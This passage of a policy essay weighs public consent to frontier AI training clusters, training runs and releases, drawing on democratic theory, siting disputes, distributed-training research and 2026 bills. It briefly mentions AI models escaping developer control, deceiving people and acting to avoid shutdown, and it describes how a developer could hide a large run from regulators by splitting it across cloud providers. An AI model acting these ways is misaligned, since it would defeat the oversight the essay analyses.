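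Miller doubts that being affected by a decision is enough to entitle someone to a vote on it. Job candidates have a lot at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can, however, demand that the committee give their interests due consideration. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* suggests building ways for outsiders to contest an AI company's decisions, which would give them more than consideration but less than a vote. Miller's point is good, but it depends on a fairly impartial committee. An AI developer with billions of dollars at stake in a release is more like one of the candidates, because it stands to gain or lose so much from the decision.

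### Everyone who has to obey

The all-subjected principle gives a say to people who are subject to a rule, usually because a government can force them to follow it. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) explains that coercion always puts one person under another's will, so in a democracy the people it constrains must be able to help decide how the state uses it. A decision can affect people without coercing them, so this principle seems to include fewer people than its rival does. It can still include foreigners, who Abizadeh argues should have a say in a country's border controls because the guards and fences coerce them too.

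The all-subjected principle leaves out most of the people at risk from AI. A company that releases a model doesn't order anyone to do anything, so the people it puts out of work or endangers are not its subjects in this sense. They are subject to the laws their governments make about AI. Americans would therefore get a say in American AI law, but people in India would not, even if an American model could harm them just as much.

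The all-subjected principle seems too narrow for a technology whose worst risks cross borders. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) concludes that it needs the all-affected principle as a supplement anyway. Another approach, which Fung and Gray attribute to Gray's chapter in their book, is to base people's influence on the power that others hold over their vital interests. A company that could put everyone's life at risk has that power even if it gives no one orders.

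### A people cannot vote on who belongs to it

Under both principles, a community that votes on whether outsiders may vote must first decide who can take part in that vote, and so on without end. The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that the question of who may vote "cannot be decided democratically" (recounted in Song, 2012, *The boundary problem in democratic theory*). In Canada's search for a repository, the developer settled the question by choosing which communities counted as hosts, and Dryden had no vote on that choice.

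Song answers that democracy rests on values, above all equality, as well as on procedure, and that we can use those values to judge a boundary. Whelan would be right only if democracy were just a procedure. The American South was undemocratic when it kept Black people from voting, whatever procedure it used to exclude them. Song thinks the state should remain the main unit because it protects equal rights and its citizens feel some solidarity with one another. Abizadeh draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same problem, arguing that a closed group can't justify its own boundary and so owes a justification to the people outside.

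Miller takes a more practical approach, asking where a decision applies and which issues it covers, as well as who makes it. If these don't match, we can change any of the three. When a county of 50,000 people votes on a training cluster, the three clearly don't match, because the outcome may affect billions. We could fix this by giving the whole world a vote on the county's zoning, or by limiting the county's vote to the building and leaving decisions about the models to someone else.

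### Which harm comes from where

That solution requires separating the harms of the data center from those of the training run and the release. The two sets of harms mostly affect different people, though they may share a cause. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the business and human rights think tank IHRB, attributes both the protests against data centers and the unease about frontier AI to affected people's lack of power.

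| Group | Main source of the harm | Where they live |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of the cluster | The building | Within a few miles |
| Electricity customers | The building and its power supply | Across the utility's territory |
| Workers whose jobs change | The release | Wherever employers use the model |
| Users | The release | Wherever the developer offers the model |
| People harmed by misuse | The release, or theft of the weights after the run | Anywhere |
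| Everyone exposed to a catastrophic failure | The training run or the release | Everywhere |

Electricity customers are affected by the computing cluster, whether or not it is used for a training run. The utility has to build lines and power stations for the cluster's peak demand, so customers' bills would rise about as much if the cluster spent its time running an old model.

Some workers are negatively affected before a model is released. IHRB counts people in the data supply chain, such as those who label training examples, among the affected groups. Users can usually stop using a model they dislike, but someone whose bank uses it to assess loans may not have that option.

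A training run can endanger people everywhere even before a release, for instance if the model escapes its developer's control.

A county's vote represents nearly all of the neighbours, some of the electricity customers and a tiny fraction of everyone else. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin argues that living near one another was only ever a proxy for how much people affect each other. Proximity is still a good guide to who is affected by noise and water, but it is almost useless for predicting who will be harmed by a model release.

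### How much should a county charge?

Suppose a developer offers to pay a county of 50,000 people to host a cluster that will train one particular frontier model. If the county cares only about its own residents, it should accept when

P > L + (n/N) × H

Here *P* is the payment and *L* is the local harm from the building. *H* is the expected harm to the whole world, meaning the damage multiplied by its probability. The county's population is *n* and the world's is *N*, about 8.2 billion. If the harm fell evenly on everyone, the county would bear *n/N* of it, or about six millionths.

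Suppose the expected global harm is $100 billion, for example from a one in a thousand chance of $100 trillion in damage. The county's share is then about $610,000, or $12 per resident. If the building also causes $20 million of local harm, any payment above $20.6 million more than covers the county's expected losses. An offer of $25 million would leave the county $4.4 million better off, while the rest of the world would bear an expected loss of almost $100 billion. The residents could consent to this with a full understanding of the risk, without anyone deceiving or pressuring them.

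Fung and Gray discuss giving people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. In this example, each county resident has about $412 at stake, about 34 times as much as anyone else, but the county as a whole has only about 0.02% of the total. If a single vote decided on both the building and the model, proportional influence would give the county almost no say, even over the noise its residents would hear.

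These numbers are invented, and some of the assumptions matter much more than others.

A larger host would count more of the harm. A state of six million people would count about $73 million. The United States would count about $4 billion, so even a federal government that served its own citizens perfectly would ignore 96% of the expected harm.

The harm might also fall unevenly. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but produces roughly a quarter of its output. If the damage were mainly economic, an American county's share might be six times larger, or nearly $4 million, which is still small compared with the local harm.

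Concern for outsiders changes the result far more. If the county counted each dollar of harm to outsiders as a tenth of a cent, it would want another $100 million. Many Swiss villagers in Wolfenschiessen were willing to accept nuclear waste out of duty to their country, so it's reasonable to expect some concern for outsiders. A county government that badly needs tax revenue may show less.

The result also changes if the catastrophe could kill everyone. Suppose the county values each resident's life at $13 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, and the developer offers $50 million more than the local harm. A purely selfish county should refuse if it thinks the project's chance of killing everyone is more than about one in 13,000. So self-interest gives some protection against very large risks, provided residents believe in them. But at that probability, the expected deaths are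 about four in the county and 630,000 worldwide.

### The same sum can block a benefit

Now suppose the model is safe and would bring the world $1 trillion in benefits, spread evenly across everyone. The county's share is about $6.1 million. If the building still causes $20 million of local harm and the developer pays nothing, the county should refuse. The model would have to be worth about $3.3 trillion to the world before the county's share offset the noise and the lost water.

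The developer can solve this problem by paying the community. If it expects to earn even 1% of that trillion dollars, it has $10 billion to cover $20 million of local harm. This is a good argument for hosting agreements, because without them a small community could reasonably turn down something of enormous value to everyone else.

People at risk from a dangerous model have no such remedy. In the first example, the county gained $4.4 million by accepting. The rest of the world could match that for about a twentieth of a cent per person, and each person would avoid an expected loss of $12. But nobody can collect the money from billions of people who mostly don't know that the county is voting, whereas the developer can pay the county through a single agreement. Payments therefore tend to correct a county's mistaken refusals but not its mistaken acceptances.

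Because a worldwide vote is impossible, Goodin's second-best solution is for international law to require compensation for the people a decision affects. If an AI developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have to take the $100 billion in harm into account itself, however the county voted. That could work for fraud or a damaged power grid, but not for the worst cases, because no company could pay $100 trillion, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate.

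All these sums apply only if the county's refusal would stop the model. If the developer can train it somewhere else, refusing prevents none of the global harm, and a selfish county has only the payment and the building to consider.

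## Can consent tied to a site govern computing that can move?

A repository needs suitable rock, but a training run needs only chips and electricity, which a developer can bring together in many places.

A developer can get around a local refusal in three ways:

- It can build the cluster in another town, state or country.
- It can split one training run across several smaller sites.
- It can train the model in one place and offer it everywhere.

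The model itself is the easiest part to move. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit line can copy that in under half an hour. A town that turns away the data center will therefore still be exposed to the model and any harm it does.

### Where refused projects go

In 2025, local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 American data center projects worth $156 billion, according to figures from the monitoring project Data Center Watch in Fortune (2026). Cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and there were more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in the third quarter of 2026 at $64 billion.

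Refusals haven't stopped the industry from expanding, though it might have grown faster without them. In May 2026 the rating agency Moody's expected six of the largest American computing companies to invest $785 billion that year and nearly $1 trillion in 2027.

A count of cancellations doesn't show whether developers built the same capacity elsewhere, and there seems to be no good count of that. Individual cases suggest they usually try. When North Coventry, Pennsylvania, turned down a small data center in February 2026, the developer planned to look elsewhere, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *North Coventry residents and leaders reject data center plan* (2026). That month, officials in Pennsylvania's Montour County refused to rezone land for data centers meant for Amazon. *Local Regulators Deny Rezoning Request for Pennsylvania Data Center Development* (Kearney, 2026) quotes analysts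 who expected Amazon and its power supplier either to try harder in the county or to find an old industrial site elsewhere in the state.

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a data center that was planned to use city water. The developer redesigned the cooling to use much less water and continued with the same site under the county's authority.

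Kump (2026) argues in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* that data centers end up wherever people cannot refuse them. That may be right, but some also go to places that want them, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a town is willing or powerless.

Competition between governments makes moving easier. By 2025, more than 30 US states exempted data center equipment from sales tax, so a legislature that ends its exemption or pauses construction may lose data centers to neighbouring states.

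Developers can also build abroad. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among the companies involved. Abu Dhabi's rulers can approve such a campus without a local vote, but exporting the most advanced chips there requires a US licence. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips, or their equivalent, to the Emirati company G42, subject to security and reporting conditions.

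A cluster in orbit would have no neighbours. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. Governments would still be involved, because companies need licences to launch and to use radio frequencies, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space.

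### How to train one model at several sites

The simplest way to split a run is to give every site its own copy of the model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe this method, known as data parallelism. Each step of training goes like this:

1. All the sites start with identical copies of the weights.
2. Each site gets a different share of the next batch of training data.
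3. Its chips work out how to adjust every weight to reduce the error on that share.
4. The sites exchange their adjustments and average them.
5. Every site applies the average, so the copies are identical again.

Waiting for the exchange in step 4 can take longer than the computing itself if the sites are far apart. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed exchanging much less often, in a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced. Each site trains alone for *H* steps. Then the sites work out how far their weights have moved on average:

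Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

*M* is the number of sites, θ_old is the set of weights they shared after the last exchange, θ_m is the set that site *m* has now, and Σ adds up the differences across the sites. In the simplest version, every site subtracts Δ from θ_old to get the average of all the sites' weights, then trains alone again from there. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which gives a better model than plain averaging. With eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

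For the trillion-weight model, each site sends 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, per exchange. If a step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange at every step, each needs a connection of about 1.6 terabits a second, which means dedicated fibre. If they exchange every 500 steps, they have 5,000 seconds to send the same data and need only about 3.2 gigabits a second, which many data centers already have.

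### How well does splitting work?

Leading developers already split training runs across sites, though they rarely disclose the distances between them. Google told the trade publication DCD that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, at multiple sites. Kryś and colleagues give Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as further examples.

Developers have trained single models across distant sites in several published tests. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 km away in Virginia, at 96% of the speed of a single site. In April 2026, Google DeepMind reported training a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports an average benchmark score of 64.1% for models trained with the looser method, compared with 64.4% for the ordinary one.

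*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, which its makers say is the largest that volunteers and small companies have trained over the ordinary internet. At least 70 participants contributed, up to 20 at a time, each with eight or more advanced chips. They alternated 20 minutes of computing with about 70 seconds of exchanging heavily compressed updates, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. The model roughly matched one of similar size that Meta released in 2023.

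That run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. This is about 1/200 of the threshold in California's and New York's AI laws. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the largest internet runs up to then had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier runs. The computing used in internet runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates the gap would close in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that such projects can gather enough chips this decade.

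Exchanging updates less often also wastes some computing, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI calculates that going from one group of chips to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If the trend continued to 10,000 groups, training would take about six times as much computing to get the same result.

A rich company can avoid most of that loss by paying for fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 sites between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia, connected by 4,800 km of cable. Even if the sites exchanged data at every step, the run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports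 that Google, Cisco and Marvell are pursuing networks that link clusters in different regions.

### Whose refusal would stop a split run?

In Epoch AI's example, 23 communities would each host part of the same training run. If each community could veto the model, a single one could overrule the other 22. If each could refuse only its own building, a developer facing one refusal would lose about 4% of its computing power and would probably go ahead with the run.

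Withdrawing consent during the run might achieve no more. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes software that keeps training when a whole site drops out and brings the site up to date when it returns. The 2026 paper tests this with simulated chip failures. The software is meant to protect against broken hardware, but it would work just as well if a town ordered its data center to shut down.

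Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could also hide a large training run from regulators by dividing it among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a job below the legal threshold. If the parts of the run exchanged data only at long intervals, the traffic would be hard to recognise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's sceptical view that governments could control AI computing only by controlling distributed computing in general, which is unrealistic. The paper accepts that frontier runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

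### What happened with hazardous waste

Hazardous waste also moved when communities refused it. In the 1980s, stricter rules and local opposition made disposal in rich countries expensive, and traders began shipping waste to poorer ones. In 1987 and 1988, an Italian-run scheme shipped nearly 4,000 tonnes of toxic waste to Koko, a small port in Nigeria, where a local man had rented out his yard for about $100 a month. After the waste was discovered, Nigeria made Italy take it back.

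The Basel Convention, which countries adopted in 1989 and which took effect in 1992, attaches consent to the shipment instead of the disposal site:

1. The exporting country notifies the importing country, and any country on the route, in writing.
2. The importing country agrees, agrees with conditions, refuses, or asks for more information.
3. The exporting country must not let the shipment leave until it has written consent and proof of a contract for sound disposal.
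4. If the exporter breaks these rules, its country must normally take the waste back.

A country can also ban imports, and other members must respect the ban. The convention gives every importing country a veto, so an exporter refused by one still needs the consent of the next. But a government can consent without asking the people who will live beside the waste. Many countries came to think that consent was too easy to buy or forge. In 1995 they agreed on an amendment banning hazardous waste exports from richer members to poorer ones, but the amendment took effect only in 2019. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it.

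Requiring consent from each country a hazard enters, as with toxic waste, would suit AI models, but it would be harder to enforce. Customs officers can open a shipping container, but model weights cross borders as ordinary internet traffic, and a rule requiring exporters to take back shipments could not work for published weights. Importing countries also had good reason to refuse toxic waste, while many people want the latest model. Even if a country banned a model, someone abroad could still use it to defraud people there.

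### Moving is slow

The best reason to think local consent still matters is that large clusters are hard to build anywhere. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) puts typical construction time at 12 to 18 months and reports a forecast that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could be late. According to Epoch AI, American requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months, though some companies avoid the queue by generating their own power.

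Companies still prefer big sites. Splitting a training run across sites adds points of failure and involves more permits and regulators, so Epoch AI expects companies to do it mainly when they can't get enough power in one place. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Prometheus*, credit Meta's newest models to its gigawatt-scale cluster. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Atlanta site could already do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month in late 2025. Sites like these are easy to see from a satellite, and each needs a huge number of scarce chips.

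A refusal can therefore delay a developer by a year or more, which is a long time in this industry. That gives a community real bargaining power over noise, water and electricity bills. It has much less power over the model, because the developer may have spare capacity elsewhere and a competitor may release something similar first. Refusals would slow frontier AI development as a whole only if enough places refused at once to make sites scarce, and by then developers would have a strong reason to split their training runs across sites or go abroad.

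### Which controls survive?

| Control | Developer builds elsewhere | Developer splits the run | Developer serves the model from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local permission | Lost | Covers one part | No effect |
| Rules on the developer | Survive if the government still has authority over the company | Survive, if regulators count all the parts together | Survive on the same condition |
| Export controls on chips | Limit which countries can host | Limit the total available abroad | Little effect |
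| Conditions on market access | Survive | Survive | Survive for hosted models |

Rules on the developer are probably the strongest of these for now, because only a few companies can afford a frontier training run. California's law already counts the computing used to train a model, wherever it took place. Moving a company's headquarters is much harder than moving a cluster, since its staff, investors and customers would have to accept the move. These rules don't apply to a foreign developer that has no business in the country.

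Export controls on chips can reach such a developer. Kryś and colleagues expect them to stay relevant because splitting a run across sites doesn't change how many chips it needs. The controls don't affect chips already abroad, and they give the choice to the country that controls the chips, not to the people the model would affect. Limits on networking equipment look weaker, since a split run can work with a few gigabits a second.

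A government can regulate any developer that wants customers in its market by setting conditions on access. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever they were trained, much as a country can ban imported waste. A government with a large market can require tests or public approval before a hosted release, but developers may stay out of a small market that does the same. Access rules also come too late to prevent harm before release, such as the theft of the weights, and they are hard to enforce against people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

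## What could a consent procedure for frontier AI look like?

A government could ask for public consent to a training cluster, a training run or a model release. Campaigners, legislators and AI companies have proposed limits on frontier AI. Some of them appeal to what the public wants, but hardly any explain how the public would decide.

### What "strong public buy-in" might mean

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until it has "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement has more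 than 71,000 signatures.

Taken literally, the second condition would give the public a veto. But the statement doesn't define the public, set the share that must agree, or name anyone to judge the result. The blogger thezvi signed it anyway to make opposition to a rush visible, and writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that detailed policies can come later. One reader replied that no technology had ever met both conditions. That is roughly true, since even new medicines need only a regulator's approval.

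The institute also released a poll. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers 2,000 American adults who answered online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. They first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Then they chose how companies should develop it:

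- 30% chose never, and 34% chose only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Together these make up the 64% that the campaign quotes.
- 16% chose either normal business processes or "as quickly as possible". Only 5% chose the latter.
- The pollster classed another 16% as ambiguous.

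Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% includes people who would leave development to normal business processes and people with no clear view.

Other answers in the same poll are hard to reconcile. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, but regulating AI "like software" was at least as popular as the pause. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation had the most support, so some of them must have supported both.

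The poll is decent evidence that Americans are uneasy about superhuman AI, but poor evidence of what they would accept. It also doesn't show that they want to decide for themselves. When asked who should determine whether and how to develop such AI, respondents most often chose international scientific bodies, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

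Citizens' assemblies give ordinary people more time to think than polls do. Organisers usually choose members by lot, pay them, and let them question experts over several meetings.

In early 2024 Belgium's government brought 60 randomly chosen people together for three weekends to discuss European policy on AI. The participants presented their recommendations to ministers, but EU negotiators had already agreed on the text of the AI Act in December 2023.

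AI companies have run similar exercises. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". OpenAI then paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public views. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, points out that the results were purely advisory and had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releases.

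Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. The participants therefore had a small influence on how a model behaves but no say in whether the company should build it. The Odyssean Institute thinks some of the participants' proposals, such as "AI should be more convenient", show that the organisers had told them too little.

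A citizens' assembly can lead to a real decision if the government promises to act on its advice. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended looser abortion laws in 2017. The government put the constitutional ban to a referendum the next year, and 66% voted to remove it.

### Who could block a model under the proposals of 2026?

The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House in July 2026, relies mainly on inspection. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes its main duties. Large developers would publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks and decisions about deployment. The very largest would also hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. Three other proposals would let the government stop a model:

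- A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.
- Anthropic has circulated a draft under which a model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds.
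- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations.

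Under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal court would decide whether to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case, and that the judges would not have to defer to its view. The judges would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Critics complain that the draft doesn't tell them to weigh the harm of letting the model go ahead. The draft would also override many state laws, and Anthropic has promised to revise its wording on them.

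*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) may reach further than its name suggests, because it covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which today's best models arguably do already. In March, Sanders had also proposed halting construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026), which would use construction as leverage to regulate the models.

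On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the AI labs would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

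Under all of these, auditors, officials, judges or the labs themselves would decide about a particular model, not the public. Voters would have some influence through the legislators they elect, and the Sanders–Casar bill would at least make Congress settle the largest question openly. The statement's second condition comes closest to a public veto, but it has no procedure. A government could build one from parts of the procedures used in the siting cases.

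### A host agreement for a training cluster

A host agreement would cover a data center and its local effects. It would apply whenever a company sought zoning, water or a tax deal for a data center that needs more than, say, 100 megawatts. The council would negotiate a contract, and residents would vote on it once they could read the terms. A nearby town facing significant effects would get its own contract, which the Canadian town of Dryden never got.

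Before the vote, the company would have to name the buildings' users, publish its figures for water, power and noise, and state whether it planned to train frontier models there. It would pay for the town's lawyers and engineers through a fund that a state university controls, and the town would keep the money even if it refused the project. If the town refused, the company could not build there, but it could look for another site. The town could withdraw its consent until construction began. After that, it would have to rely on the contract, which might let it limit the site's power use if the company broke its promises.

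### National approval before a training run

This approval would apply to any training run above a computing threshold, counting all the sites together. The threshold needs to be chosen carefully, because a country can't hold a national vote every week. The FRONTIER Act and California's law both use 10²⁶ operations, about five times the computing used to train GPT-4. By late 2025, Microsoft's Atlanta site alone could do a run of that size roughly every week.

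The legislature or the voters could set a limit on how capable a model developers may aim for, and a regulator would approve each run within that limit. A developer that wanted to go further would need a new public decision. The limit would resemble those that OpenAI's leaders want, except that the labs would not set it. The United States has no national referendums, so Congress would have to decide, perhaps after hearing from a citizens' assembly.

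Voters would see a forecast of the abilities that the higher limit would allow, the record of earlier forecasts, and the test results that would stop a run. A levy on developers would pay for advice, but the regulator would choose the evaluators. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's draft would instead let labs pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

If the country refused, no company under its authority could do the training run, at home or abroad. If it consented, it could still withdraw consent during the run by ordering the developer to stop and delete the saved weights. Once the model was finished, withdrawing consent would mean deleting it, which would work only if no copies had left the developer's control.

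### Approval before a release

Under a consent procedure, a developer would need approval to offer a much more capable model to the public or to publish its weights. A panel of about 100 people chosen by lot could study the question for two months and then decide. Cambridge's review board did something similar for recombinant DNA, but it only advised the city council. For the panel's answer to count as consent, the panel would need a conditional veto, meaning that its refusal would stand unless the legislature overrode it within a fixed time.

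The developer would give the panel a statement, like those used in environmental review, that compares the release with more cautious options. It would also pay a fee that the panel could spend on its own scientists. If the panel refused an open-weight release, the developer could still ask to offer the model as a hosted service, or come back with new evidence. The panel could withdraw approval of a hosted model at any time, but its approval of an open-weight release would become final once the weights were published, because nobody can recall the copies.

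The Odyssean Institute says democratising AI can mean letting everyone use it or letting the public govern it. Some developers describe open-weight releases as democratic in themselves, but a company that publishes weights without asking anyone has democratised AI only in the first sense.

### Austria votes on a finished reactor

On 5 November 1978, Austria held a binding referendum on a law Parliament had passed to let a finished nuclear power station start operating. Publicly owned utilities had built the station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. About 50.5% voted no, a margin of roughly 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The reactor never ran, and Parliament banned nuclear power stations that December and wrote the ban into the constitution in 1999.

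The vote settled what would happen to that reactor by a tiny margin, without destabilizing the country's politics. Supporters of the plant spent years trying to reverse the result, but only by legal means. Austrians could also reject the reactor without rejecting the government that wanted it, and they re-elected that government six months later.

The voters' reasons are less clear. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he would resign if they voted no, which probably persuaded some of his opponents to vote against the plant. The result also depended on which provinces were included. Lower Austria, where the plant stands, narrowly voted yes, while more than 80% of voters in Vorarlberg, at the other end of the country, voted no.

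Austrian votes could not protect the country from reactors in neighbouring states. The Czech plant at Temelín, about 50 km from the border, started up in 2000 despite years of Austrian protest.

Austria's vote on the finished Zwentendorf reactor shows the risk of waiting until an AI model is built to ask for consent. A reactor that never starts is harmless, but a developer that loses a vote on a finished model still has the weights, which someone could steal. A late vote also puts pressure on people to say yes so that the money already spent isn't wasted, though Austrians narrowly voted no.

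### Do voters know enough?

Many people know little about what AI can do, so slogans could decide a national vote on a technical threshold. In the Bryson Gillette poll, just under half of respondents correctly judged whether AI can already deceive people.

Supporters of public consent sometimes reply that informed people want more caution. In the poll, 79% of those who scored highest on knowledge of AI thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. But part of that gap comes from the scoring, which gave credit for believing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People already worried about AI would tend to believe this and so score higher.

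A stronger reply is that much of the decision isn't technical. Experts can estimate the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how large a risk other people should bear in return for new medicines. Cambridge's board also showed that lay people can handle a difficult subject if they have months to study it and can question both sides. Those conditions favour a panel over a referendum for most decisions.

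### What if one group, or one country, says no?

A single refusal can deprive many people of something they want. In the same poll, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and a cure that arrives ten years late doesn't help a patient who needs it now. A country can limit this danger by letting towns veto only buildings, letting the legislature override a panel, and making every refusal expire after a year unless the decision-makers renew it.

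Rivals abroad may not wait, though. Suppose a country's developers are eight months ahead. A two-month review before each release would leave them six months ahead, as long as they could keep working on the next model during the review. A two-month review before each training run could shorten the lead further, because each generation of models would add another two months of delay. With two generations a year, the lead would be gone in two years. A country could lose less of its lead by reviewing plans while the previous model is still training, or by voting only on rare increases in the limit.

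In its 2023 proposal, OpenAI doubted that anyone could stop superintelligence without something like a global surveillance regime. thezvi discusses a related objection to the Statement on Superintelligence by the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible unless countries coordinate, and that coordinating would require a global body with dangerous powers. Others replied that governments already ban unsafe technologies without concentrating power in that way. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

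Ball's worry is partly justified. A national refusal delays development, and for how long depends on how far behind foreign developers are and whether they can get chips.

### Can money produce a yes?

Developers could spend heavily to win a vote, as officials did in Gyeongju. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom thezvi quotes, remembers hearing at the company, "We need to sell the public on AGI" (human-level AI). The worry was that people might otherwise not let OpenAI build it. Opponents have money too, and the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026.

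A government could let an independent body write the referendum question and set the date, and give both sides equal public money. Spending caps would be difficult in the United States, where the Supreme Court has struck down limits on corporate spending in referendum campaigns. Panels are harder to sway with advertising because nobody knows in advance who will serve, though whoever picks the witnesses has a lot of influence over them.

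Even genuine consent covers only the people who gave it. If Americans approved a model, they would not have consented for Indians or Brazilians, just as Czech approval of the Temelín nuclear plant did not bind Austrians. Once the model's weights were published, other governments' rules could not protect their citizens from someone using them abroad. So a country has a better claim to refuse such a release alone than to approve it alone, though refusal would also deprive foreigners of the model's benefits.

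### Himmelreich's case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI are a mistake, and gives five reasons:

1. A company that builds AI doesn't rule people as a government does, so its decisions don't need the same democratic justification.
2. Legislatures, regulators and courts already give the public control, and new procedures would duplicate them.
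3. Participation is "resource intensive", and people with spare time and money will dominate it.
4. It is also "morally myopic", because participants overlook problems that don't affect people like them.
5. More participation doesn't cure the injustices that make people ask for it.

Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies that carry out public decisions. The Odyssean Institute quotes these criticisms and agrees that most current exercises are superficial, but concludes that participation needs real authority.

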